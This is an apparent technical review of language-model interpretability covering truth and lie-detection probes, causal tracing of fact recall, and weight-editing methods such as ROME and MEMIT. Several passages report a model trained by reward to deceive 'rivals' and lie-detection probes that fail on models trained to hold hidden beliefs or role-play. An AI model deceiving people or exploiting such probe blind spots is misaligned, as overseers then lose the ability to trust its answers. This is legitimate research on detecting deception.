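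| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network could learn nearly any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Its slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may just mean that words are easier to identify there.

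*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for always giving a word the same label, when a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is then pure memorisation, which makes the control task unlike any real language task. Control tasks also can't show whether a probe has learned the target or another property that coincides with it in the labels, so a highly selective linear probe could still detect "closely associated" rather than "true".

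Researchers can, however, design a control to test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

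Another control replaces the model's weights with random ones. When Bao and colleagues did this to Llama 3.1 8B, four kinds of truth probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The distinction these probes found therefore came from the model's trained weights, not from the probes themselves.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, Marks and Tegmark added their probe directions to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and subtracted them from the activations of true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect on the model's true-or-false output, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as true ones, or the reverse.

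In Llama 2 13B, after training on statements about cities and their negations, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse. The logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and 0.52, although both probes classified these statements about equally well. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text detected truth poorly overall, but its difference-of-means direction still scored 0.70 and 0.54. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction will change an answer. Similarly, researchers can decode directions for a source's authority, but these have little effect on answers.

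### Early truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), these probes worked on subjects left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment and found that accuracy fell by roughly 20% when the statements contained negations. Negation should not reduce the accuracy of a probe that detects truth, so the drop suggested that the probes had learned something else.

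Marks and Tegmark used simpler data and harder tests of transfer. They trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, these probes were more than 95% accurate. The probes detected more than how likely the text was. Among negated statements about Spanish words, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89, and probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on statements like these.

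*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later checked whether the wording alone could explain the transfer. A classifier trained on the words of the city statements and their negations scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. But transfer accuracy from "larger than" to "smaller than" was only 0.07 in the 13B model, whose probe almost exactly reversed true and false, and 0.55 in the 70B model.

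Poulis and colleagues found that the reversal depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10 and recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that flips when a sentence contains "not" accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that doesn't flip. The two were about equal by layer 12, and the second dominated in later layers. Testing a layer 6 probe only on affirmative statements would therefore miss the problem.

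### Tests on new tasks, instructions and wording

Azizian and colleagues tested transfer on the model's own answers rather than on ready-made statements. For each of seven sets of questions, they trained a probe to predict whether Qwen 2.5 7B had answered correctly, then tested it on the other six. Probes transferred among three sets of general knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Pairs with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. Even when a probe was trained on six sets at once, its performance dropped substantially on the seventh.

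A probe trained on an easy task can also do poorly on a harder version. Poulis and colleagues kept to facts about cities but used statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on this task scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information. A probe trained on the two-city version, which the model can solve without counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city version. In arithmetic, probes trained on expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three.

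They also compared prompts that only gave the model a statement to read with prompts that first asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the probe directions from the two conditions were nearly at right angles in the early and middle layers, and probes trained without the question lost accuracy sharply at some layers when it was added. However, the question sometimes helped. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to facts about cities without the question, but averaged 0.96 with it. A developer who adds a line to the system prompt may therefore need to test the probe again.

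All these tests train a probe on one kind of data and apply it to another, so a failure could come from the probe or from the model. To separate the two, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered simple statements and trained new probes on the altered versions. The changes included typos, stray punctuation, different word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on the original statements. In all four model families tested, even the newly trained probes got worse as the text became less like ordinary writing. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly.

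Negation was an exception, since a neural network probe trained on negated statements did as well as one trained on the originals. Apparently each kind of statement is separable on its own, but the direction that works for one fails for the other. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) similarly found that negation and a change of data source made probes fail on medical questions, while changes in formality mostly did not.

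Researchers still disagree about the shape of what the probes detect. According to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, some recent work finds a single direction that simple probes capture almost fully, while other work finds several dimensions and better results with small neural networks. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a middle position, in which some truth directions are general and others are specific to one domain. That would fit the results of Azizian and colleagues, who found some transfer between similar tasks and little between distant ones.

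### Do probes work better in more capable models?

Bao and colleagues argue that the failures on negation come from weak models rather than weak probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. In Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the version of that model trained to follow instructions.

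A probe only needed an AUROC above 0.5 to pass, so one that passed may still be a poor detector. The choice of layer may also explain part of the pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used layers 12 and 13, roughly where Poulis and colleagues found that the direction that flips when "not" is added was as strong as the one that doesn't flip. Probes on a later layer might have passed on more topics.

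Other work supports the link with capability. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of 14 small models, finds that the larger the share of facts a model can't produce, the further a single direction falls behind a full linear probe. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes transferred better in the larger models they tested. But Haller and colleagues found that small changes to the text led to the steepest decline in their largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the gentlest in the 4B version of Gemma 3. A larger model may represent the truth of clean, simple statements more consistently and still do worse on messy ones.

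Lie-detection probes have the same limit. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights. When prompts gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used a gentler test, asking three models to play characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes it tested on 8,916 human-reviewed answers failed to flag the falsehoods.

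### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A probe can fail even when the model, the layer and the question all stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B with general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The probe read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", so the researchers could test both answers to every question.

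The researchers first told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed too, which suggested it was detecting the expected answer rather than the factual one. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the direction learned from the new data would track facts under both conditions.

Even this direction reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers about the topic as more factual than true ones. Its readings on general questions stayed mostly correct, so checking it on those questions during the conversation would not have revealed the problem. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78% to 0%, but on general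 questions it was still 95%.

Replaying a script from another model had a similar effect, so the model didn't have to write the conversation itself. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories changed the readings much less, and the 4B version of Gemma 3 showed little change. The researchers think the representations follow the role the model is playing.

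Steering was unreliable for the same reason. Adding a direction the researchers had found made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the conversation about chakras. It still worked roughly as intended after the conversation about consciousness, so steering that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

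On ordinary questions, the true answer is also the one the model should give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates the problem this creates for probes, using a secret bit, 0 or 1, in the system prompt. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. In conversations with allies, the labels "the bit is 1" and "the correct move is to answer 1" are identical. A probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either one, and more examples of the same kind would not show which.

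In conversations with rivals, the true answer and the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the first has an AUROC of 1 − a for the second. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it deceived rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't mean the model had stopped representing the truth.

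The second set of probes had about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The prompt also contained the bit, so the probes may have only detected a copy of it. Good decoding also didn't give control over the answer. When Jayabahu added the successful probes' direction to the activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

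Retraining a probe for every new prompt can also wrongly suggest that the model has changed. Under one instruction to Llama 3.1 8B, a newly trained probe and one trained earlier under a different instruction were both 100% accurate on allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the new probe scored 0.080 and the earlier one scored 0.986. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds of result before concluding that the model has changed.

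### Using a probe to check a source

A probe trained to detect whether an answer came from the document or the model's memory can learn to detect something else. If the two sources agree in every training example, the labels can't distinguish them. If the examples of answering from memory have no document in the prompt, the probe only needs to detect whether a document is present. The training set therefore needs documents that contradict the model's memory, with examples in the same format where the model followed the document and where it didn't.

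Bao and colleagues found that truth probes trained on general facts could also distinguish right from wrong answers to questions about a passage in the prompt. Such probes are therefore useful for checking answers, but a high reading can't show whether the support came from the passage or from memory.

They also used a probe to filter 20 sampled answers to each trivia question. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, compared with 55.3% of all answers. By these figures, about a fifth of the rejected answers were correct, and the probe accepted nearly two-thirds of all wrong answers.

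False alarms are a particular problem when the error a probe looks for is rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 answers wrongly rely on memory, and that a probe catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 58 or 59 answers, of which 49 or 50 would be false alarms. As *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* notes, developers mostly use a probe that needs little compute to trigger a check that needs more. To test whether an answer came from memory, that check could be to run the question again with a changed document.

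Before relying on the alarm, an operator would need to test it with the model, layer, instructions, topics and conversation lengths in actual use. The probe only reads activations, so even a correct alarm doesn't change the answer. The operator can withhold that answer, but must change the prompt, the activations or the weights to get a different one.

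## Finding where in the network a fact is recalled

To change a fact in the weights, a developer first has to decide which weights to change. A probe gives little guidance, because it can find the answer in a layer that didn't supply it. Patching can show which activations the answer depends on, and causal tracing is the best-known way of applying it to facts. Results from causal tracing guided the design of widely used editing methods, but later experiments cast doubt on whether those results show where to edit.

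### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. It compares three runs on a prompt that names a subject, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first block. The noise is about three times as large as the normal variation among token vectors, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
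3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but put back one activation from the clean run, at one layer and position. The later layers then compute from it as usual.

Two differences in the probability of the correct answer summarise the result:

total effect = p(clean) − p(corrupted)

indirect effect = p(restored) − p(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.4, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.399. Repeating this restoration for every layer and position maps where the model carries information about the fact.

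Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring activations helped most at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers and at the end of the prompt in the last layers. The second result is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half the loss.

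Restoring only what the MLP layers add at the subject's last token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring only what the attention layers add brought back 1.6. Researchers usually restore five or ten adjacent MLP layers together in this test, so a peak marks a range of layers.

The researchers also tested whether recall depends on the middle MLP layers. They restored the residual stream at an early layer but held the later MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. The restoration then lost its effect. Restoring activations at higher layers still had most of its effect, apparently because those activations already included the MLP layers' contribution. Holding the attention layers fixed in the same way did not produce this difference between early and higher layers.

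From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has learned about it. Attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Meng and colleagues' proposal builds on a 2021 paper by Geva, Schuster and colleagues, which described MLP layers as memories that match a key and return a value. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions of this idea. In the 2021 version, each row of W₁ in the MLP formula W₂ f(W₁x) is a key and the matching column of W₂ is its value, so each neuron is a separate memory. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole list k = f(W₁x) as one key, which W₂ turns into a value, so a fact can involve many neurons at once.

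A single matrix can store many such pairs. If the keys have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, one can build it as

W₂ = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Each term turns its own key into its value and every other key into zero, so W₂k₁ = v₁. When keys overlap, their values mix, so if k₁ and k₂ have an overlap of 0.1, looking up k₁ returns v₁ + 0.1v₂. Changing the value stored for one subject can therefore slightly change what the layer returns for similar subjects. ROME, the editing method from the same paper as causal tracing, changes W₂ in one layer so that the subject's key leads to a new value.

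### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows where information is, but not how it gets from the subject to the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this by blocking attention between chosen positions. They used about 1,200 facts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights.

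Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which says what kind of fact is wanted, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. These and further tests led to a description of recall in three steps.

First, early MLP layers add many related facts to the vector at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the words readable from this vector at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Nearly half of the top 50 words at this position in the upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early MLP layers, ten at a time, cut this share by about 88% on average, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

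Second, attention carries the request, such as "is owned by", to the last position. Third, attention layers there use the request to extract the right fact from the enriched subject. In 68.2% of the prompts, the model's answer was the top word in what at least one attention layer added to the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so extraction involves more than copying the most prominent word.

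Some facts appear to be stored in the attention layers themselves. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of at least one attention head linked a subject token directly to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. Editing the MLP layers leaves these weights unchanged. The finding is approximate because Geva and colleagues translated both the activations and the weights into words, much as the logit lens does.

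### Recall in newer models

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, support the early enrichment of the subject but find it less orderly than a single peak suggests. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, by freezing the subject's activations after a given layer and checking whether the model still answered correctly. The earliest layer at which it did averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

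The researchers then looked for the smallest set of layers, or path, that had to process the subject for the model to recall the fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process her name and inserted activations from a prompt about Bill Gates at the layers in between. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. Nearly all facts needed several layers, and 33% of the paths in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer in between.

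When the search could continue into later layers, it found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended about ten layers deeper. Hochman and colleagues say their search probably missed other paths, and they don't know whether the models use the deeper ones in ordinary runs.

A layer may also partly reverse what the previous layer added to the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this tendency in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, where the additions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, where enrichment takes place. It was absent in GPT-2, so the steady build-up that researchers described in that model may not occur in newer ones.

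Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the later steps in *From Parameters to Answers* by separating the request from the fact it retrieves. They asked Qwen 2.5 3B which continent a country is in and found directions in its activations at the end of the question that distinguish a request about Kenya from one about China. These directions identified the requested country from the first layer onwards, but changing them had a detectable effect on the answer only from layer 28 of 36. The model had already begun to represent the continent by then, so the request and retrieval steps overlap.

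The directions were also only part of the mechanism. Reversing them at layer 32 changed the preferred answer for 15 of 96 questions and removing them changed none, while replacing the whole activation changed all 96. In a related test, Llama 3.2 3B had no sustained range of layers in which the request affected the retrieved fact, so the timing in Qwen may not hold for other models.

### Does the map show where to edit?

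If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing there should work best. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a choice based on averaged maps, but many individual facts peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1–3 or 16–20. The researchers used ROME to replace each correct answer with a false one, trying nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

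rewrite score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

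One reason for caution is that tracing had little variation to predict, since ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. However, the result also held for rephrased prompts, effects on neighbouring facts, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. In one task, designed to match causal tracing as closely as possible, they changed the weights until the model gave the correct answer despite noise on the subject. This task showed the clearest link, but tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

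This is likely because restoring an activation shows where the model carries information about a fact during one run, while overwriting a weight shows where a change can override that information. For example, if five middle layers together add 6 points to the score of "Seattle", an edit to a different layer that adds 12 points to the score of "Paris" can change the answer without altering any of the five.

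A case described by Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. When GPT-2 XL was given the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", words related to South Africa first appeared among the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was the top word by layer 24. The model seems to have processed the new fact differently from the one it had learned in training.

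### What remains of the case for localisation

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, which offers a partial defence. If they are right, only the average map should matter for editing, not how the maps of individual facts differ. But ROME also worked well outside the middle layers, so even the average map is little help in deciding which layers to avoid.

The map has been more useful for choosing a token position. Hase and colleagues agree that tracing helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. They add that comparing results fact by fact would give stronger evidence. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a step the model needs to reach the answer, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

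*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) measured how four methods of editing facts changed each layer's contribution to the old and new answers in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one.

Using this to choose layers for a steering method gave mixed results. In GPT-2 XL, the method averaged 0.96 on a standard set of editing tests, compared with 0.93 for one that steers only the last layer. On tests of related facts in Llama 2 7B, it averaged 0.42, below ROME's 0.50. Knowing which layers an edit affects may therefore help, but these layers differ from the ones causal tracing finds before the edit.

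### When other layers compensate

Another way to find where a model recalls a fact is to remove a layer's contribution and see whether the answer gets worse. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that this can be misleading. They gave factual prompts to a model with 7 billion weights from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance both by how much its output directly raised the score of the model's top answer and by how far that score fell when they replaced the output with outputs from other prompts.

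For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the top answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though removal also disrupts later layers that rely on it. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. If a layer adds 4 points, and removing it leads a later attention layer to add 2 more and the MLP layers to subtract 1 less, the score falls by only 1 point.

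Some training methods randomly switch off parts of a network, which would encourage it to develop backups. This model was trained without such methods but still partly compensated for the removed layer. A small drop after removing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is unimportant.

The same problem affects attempts to delete a fact, because other layers may still supply it after a developer disables the layers that normally recall it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested unlearning methods that change only selected weights. Even when they knew which weights held the target information, changing only those weights did not always give a better balance between forgetting it and keeping everything else.

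### How wording and method change the map

Tracing the same fact can point to different layers when the prompt changes. Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" in GPT-2 XL with three prompts about the Eiffel Tower. The peak was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, changing the prompt moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few cases, and the peaks stayed in the same broad region, but the shifts make it hard to assign a fact to a single layer.

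The wording can also give the model a shortcut. In two prompts that ended in "downtown", "Seattle" was already among the top ten words at layer 2 or 3, far earlier than the tracing peak. When "downtown" appeared earlier in the sentence, this early signal disappeared. Benz and colleagues think the model was associating "downtown" with "Seattle", independently of the Space Needle.

The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Adding noise to the subject gives the model an input unlike any in its training data. The subject can instead be swapped for another real one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares the two methods on facts in GPT-2 XL and reports a much weaker peak in the MLP layers with swapped subjects than with noise.

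Patching a single direction can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) searched an MLP layer's inner activations for a direction that would change where the model places the Eiffel Tower, using a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching along that direction changed the answer, but patching the layer's entire activation had almost no effect.

An example with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the layer's second matrix uses only the second number. The activation is (0, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (2, 0) for the Colosseum, so the difference between them can't affect the output. But patching along the direction (1, 1) turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). The second number is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the output changes. A successful patch along a direction therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

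### Using a localisation map

For a developer who wants to edit a stored fact, an averaged map is a reasonable guide to the token position and a starting range of layers, but not to the best layer for a particular fact. Trying several layers and comparing the edited models on rephrased and neighbouring questions gives more direct evidence. Maps made with several wordings, and with both noise and swapped subjects, can show whether a peak is stable, though even a stable peak doesn't show that the fact is absent elsewhere.

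A map of where a network recalls a stored fact doesn't apply to a fact given in the prompt. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports a test with the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and a matching prompt that names the dog Rocky. Copying the activation at "dog" in the question from the first run into the second had no effect on the answer in either of the two models tested. The answer switched completely when the activation at the name was copied instead, up to the late layers.

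A similar patch could help check whether an answer came from a document. If replacing the activations at the price in the document with those for a different price changes the answer, the model used the document on that run. But no model could have memorised this dog's name, so a developer would need to repeat the test with documents that contradict what the model learned in training.

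## Changing one fact in the weights

Once a developer has chosen a layer, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, can change a fact stored in GPT-2 XL in about two seconds on one graphics processor. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME first finds a key for the Space Needle and a value that leads the model to answer "Paris". It then changes W₂ in the chosen layer so that the key produces the value, while disturbing the matrix's other outputs as little as possible.

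### Choosing a key and a value

The key is the list f(W₁x), and W₂ (W for short) turns it into the value. In GPT-2 XL, W has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so it contains about 10 million weights.

To get the key k, ROME runs the model on text that ends in "Space Needle" and records f(W₁x) at the last token of the name. These numbers also depend on the words before the name, so ROME averages them over a set of short random openings. Without the openings, ROME's overall score in Meng and colleagues' tests fell from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100.

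ROME finds the value v by gradient descent. It replaces the layer's output at the last token of the name with a trial vector, then adjusts that vector in up to 20 steps so that the rest of the network gives "Paris" a high probability as the tower's location. The weights stay fixed during this search. A second term in the loss penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", because a vector that favours "Paris" could also make the model describe the tower as something else. The penalty doesn't always prevent this. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

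The key identifies the subject but not what is being asked about it. In "The Space Needle is located in", attention can't carry information back from "located" to "Needle", so the activations at the name are the same as in a sentence about the tower's height. According to *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the key encodes the subject, and the value encodes both the relation and the new answer. The new value therefore enters the residual stream whenever the tower's name appears, and the edit affects only the tower's location only if later layers don't use that value when the question is about something else.

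*ALOE* (2026) separates what an edit writes from which activations receive it. If too few activations receive the change, the model gives the new answer only to the original wording, and if too many do, the edit also changes answers that should stay the same. Because the subject is the key, an edit works in only one direction. A prompt such as "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" uses a key for Seattle, so changing that answer takes a second edit.

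### Solving for the change

The edited matrix W + Δ must turn k into v. If r = v − Wk is the gap between the wanted output and the current one, the condition is

Δk = r

Many matrices satisfy this, and ROME picks the one with the least effect on other keys. Let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text. The edit moves their outputs by ΔK, and the total squared movement is

‖ΔK‖² = trace(ΔCΔᵀ), where C = KKᵀ

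C is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting the mean). It measures how active each entry of a key tends to be, and which entries tend to be active together. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys recorded at tokens throughout Wikipedia articles. They state the problem slightly differently, as keeping (W + Δ)K close to the values that W already stores. They assume that training has made W the best possible fit to those values, in which case the solution is the same.

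To minimise the movement while keeping Δk = r, one introduces a vector of multipliers, Λ, and sets the derivative to zero:

ΔC = Λkᵀ, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Putting this into Δk = r gives Λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The change is therefore

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit is a column of 1,600 numbers multiplied by a row of 6,400 numbers, which makes it a "rank-one" matrix. It can change all 10 million weights, but 8,000 numbers are enough to describe it.

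The same formula shows what happens to any other key q:

Δq = r × (qᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit moves every output along r, by an amount that depends on how much q overlaps with k after C reduces the weight of common directions. If another Seattle landmark has a key similar to the Space Needle's, the edit moves that landmark's output towards Paris too.

### A worked example

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that the first number of a value supports "Seattle" and the second supports "Paris". Writing matrices row by row, let

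W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], k = (1, 1), v = (0, 2), C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]]

In this C, the first entry of a key has four times the mean square of the second, so it is usually much more active. A key like (1, 0) is therefore common in ordinary text, and one like (0, 1) is rare.

The current output for k is Wk = (1, 1), so the gap is r = (−1, 1). Next, C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25, and dividing the first by the second gives the row (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying the column r by this row gives

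Δ = [[−0.2, −0.8], [0.2, 0.8]]

The edited matrix maps (1, 1) to (0, 2), as intended. It also moves the output for the common key (1, 0) by (−0.2, 0.2) and the output for the rare key (0, 1) by (−0.8, 0.8).

If C treated both entries alike, the change would be [[−0.5, −0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], and the outputs for both keys would move by half of r. The squares of its entries add up to 1, compared with 1.36 for ROME's change, so it is the smaller edit by that measure. But it moves the outputs for ordinary keys by a total of 2.5 on the squared measure, compared with 1.6 for ROME, which minimises the effect on typical text rather than the size of the weight change.

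This choice is sensible, but it shifts the side effects onto unusual subjects. In the example, the rare key's output changes from (0, 1) to (−0.8, 1.8). A developer who tested the edited model only on common subjects would miss most of the disturbance.

### Many facts and several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. It puts all the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the wanted values in V₁, and computes

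Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same two aims, preserving old outputs and memorising new ones. ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between the two aims. In the worked example, with C₀ = C, MEMIT would move the output for (1, 1) only 56% of the way to its target. Doubling C₀ would lower this to 38%. Doubling C would not change ROME's edit, because the scale of C cancels out in its formula.

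MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which keeps the change to each one small. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, a range chosen with causal tracing. For each fact, it first finds a target vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 8. Then it works upwards from layer 3. At each layer, it divides the remaining gap between the current layer 8 vector and the target equally among the layers still to be edited, so layer 3 takes a sixth, layer 4 takes a fifth of the rest, and so on until layer 8 takes all that is left.

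After editing each layer, MEMIT runs the model again and remeasures the gap, because a change in one layer alters the activations in the next. Suppose the gap is 6 units and layer 3 should close 1 unit of it but closes only 0.4. The remaining gap is 5.6 units, so the target for layer 4 becomes 1.12. Later layers can therefore make up for shortfalls in earlier ones, but a shortfall at layer 8, the last layer edited, remains.

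### Protecting chosen keys

AlphaEdit, the method of Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaces MEMIT's compromise with a restriction. It collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and builds a projection P that turns each of these keys into zero. It then uses only changes of the form ΔP. Since PK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

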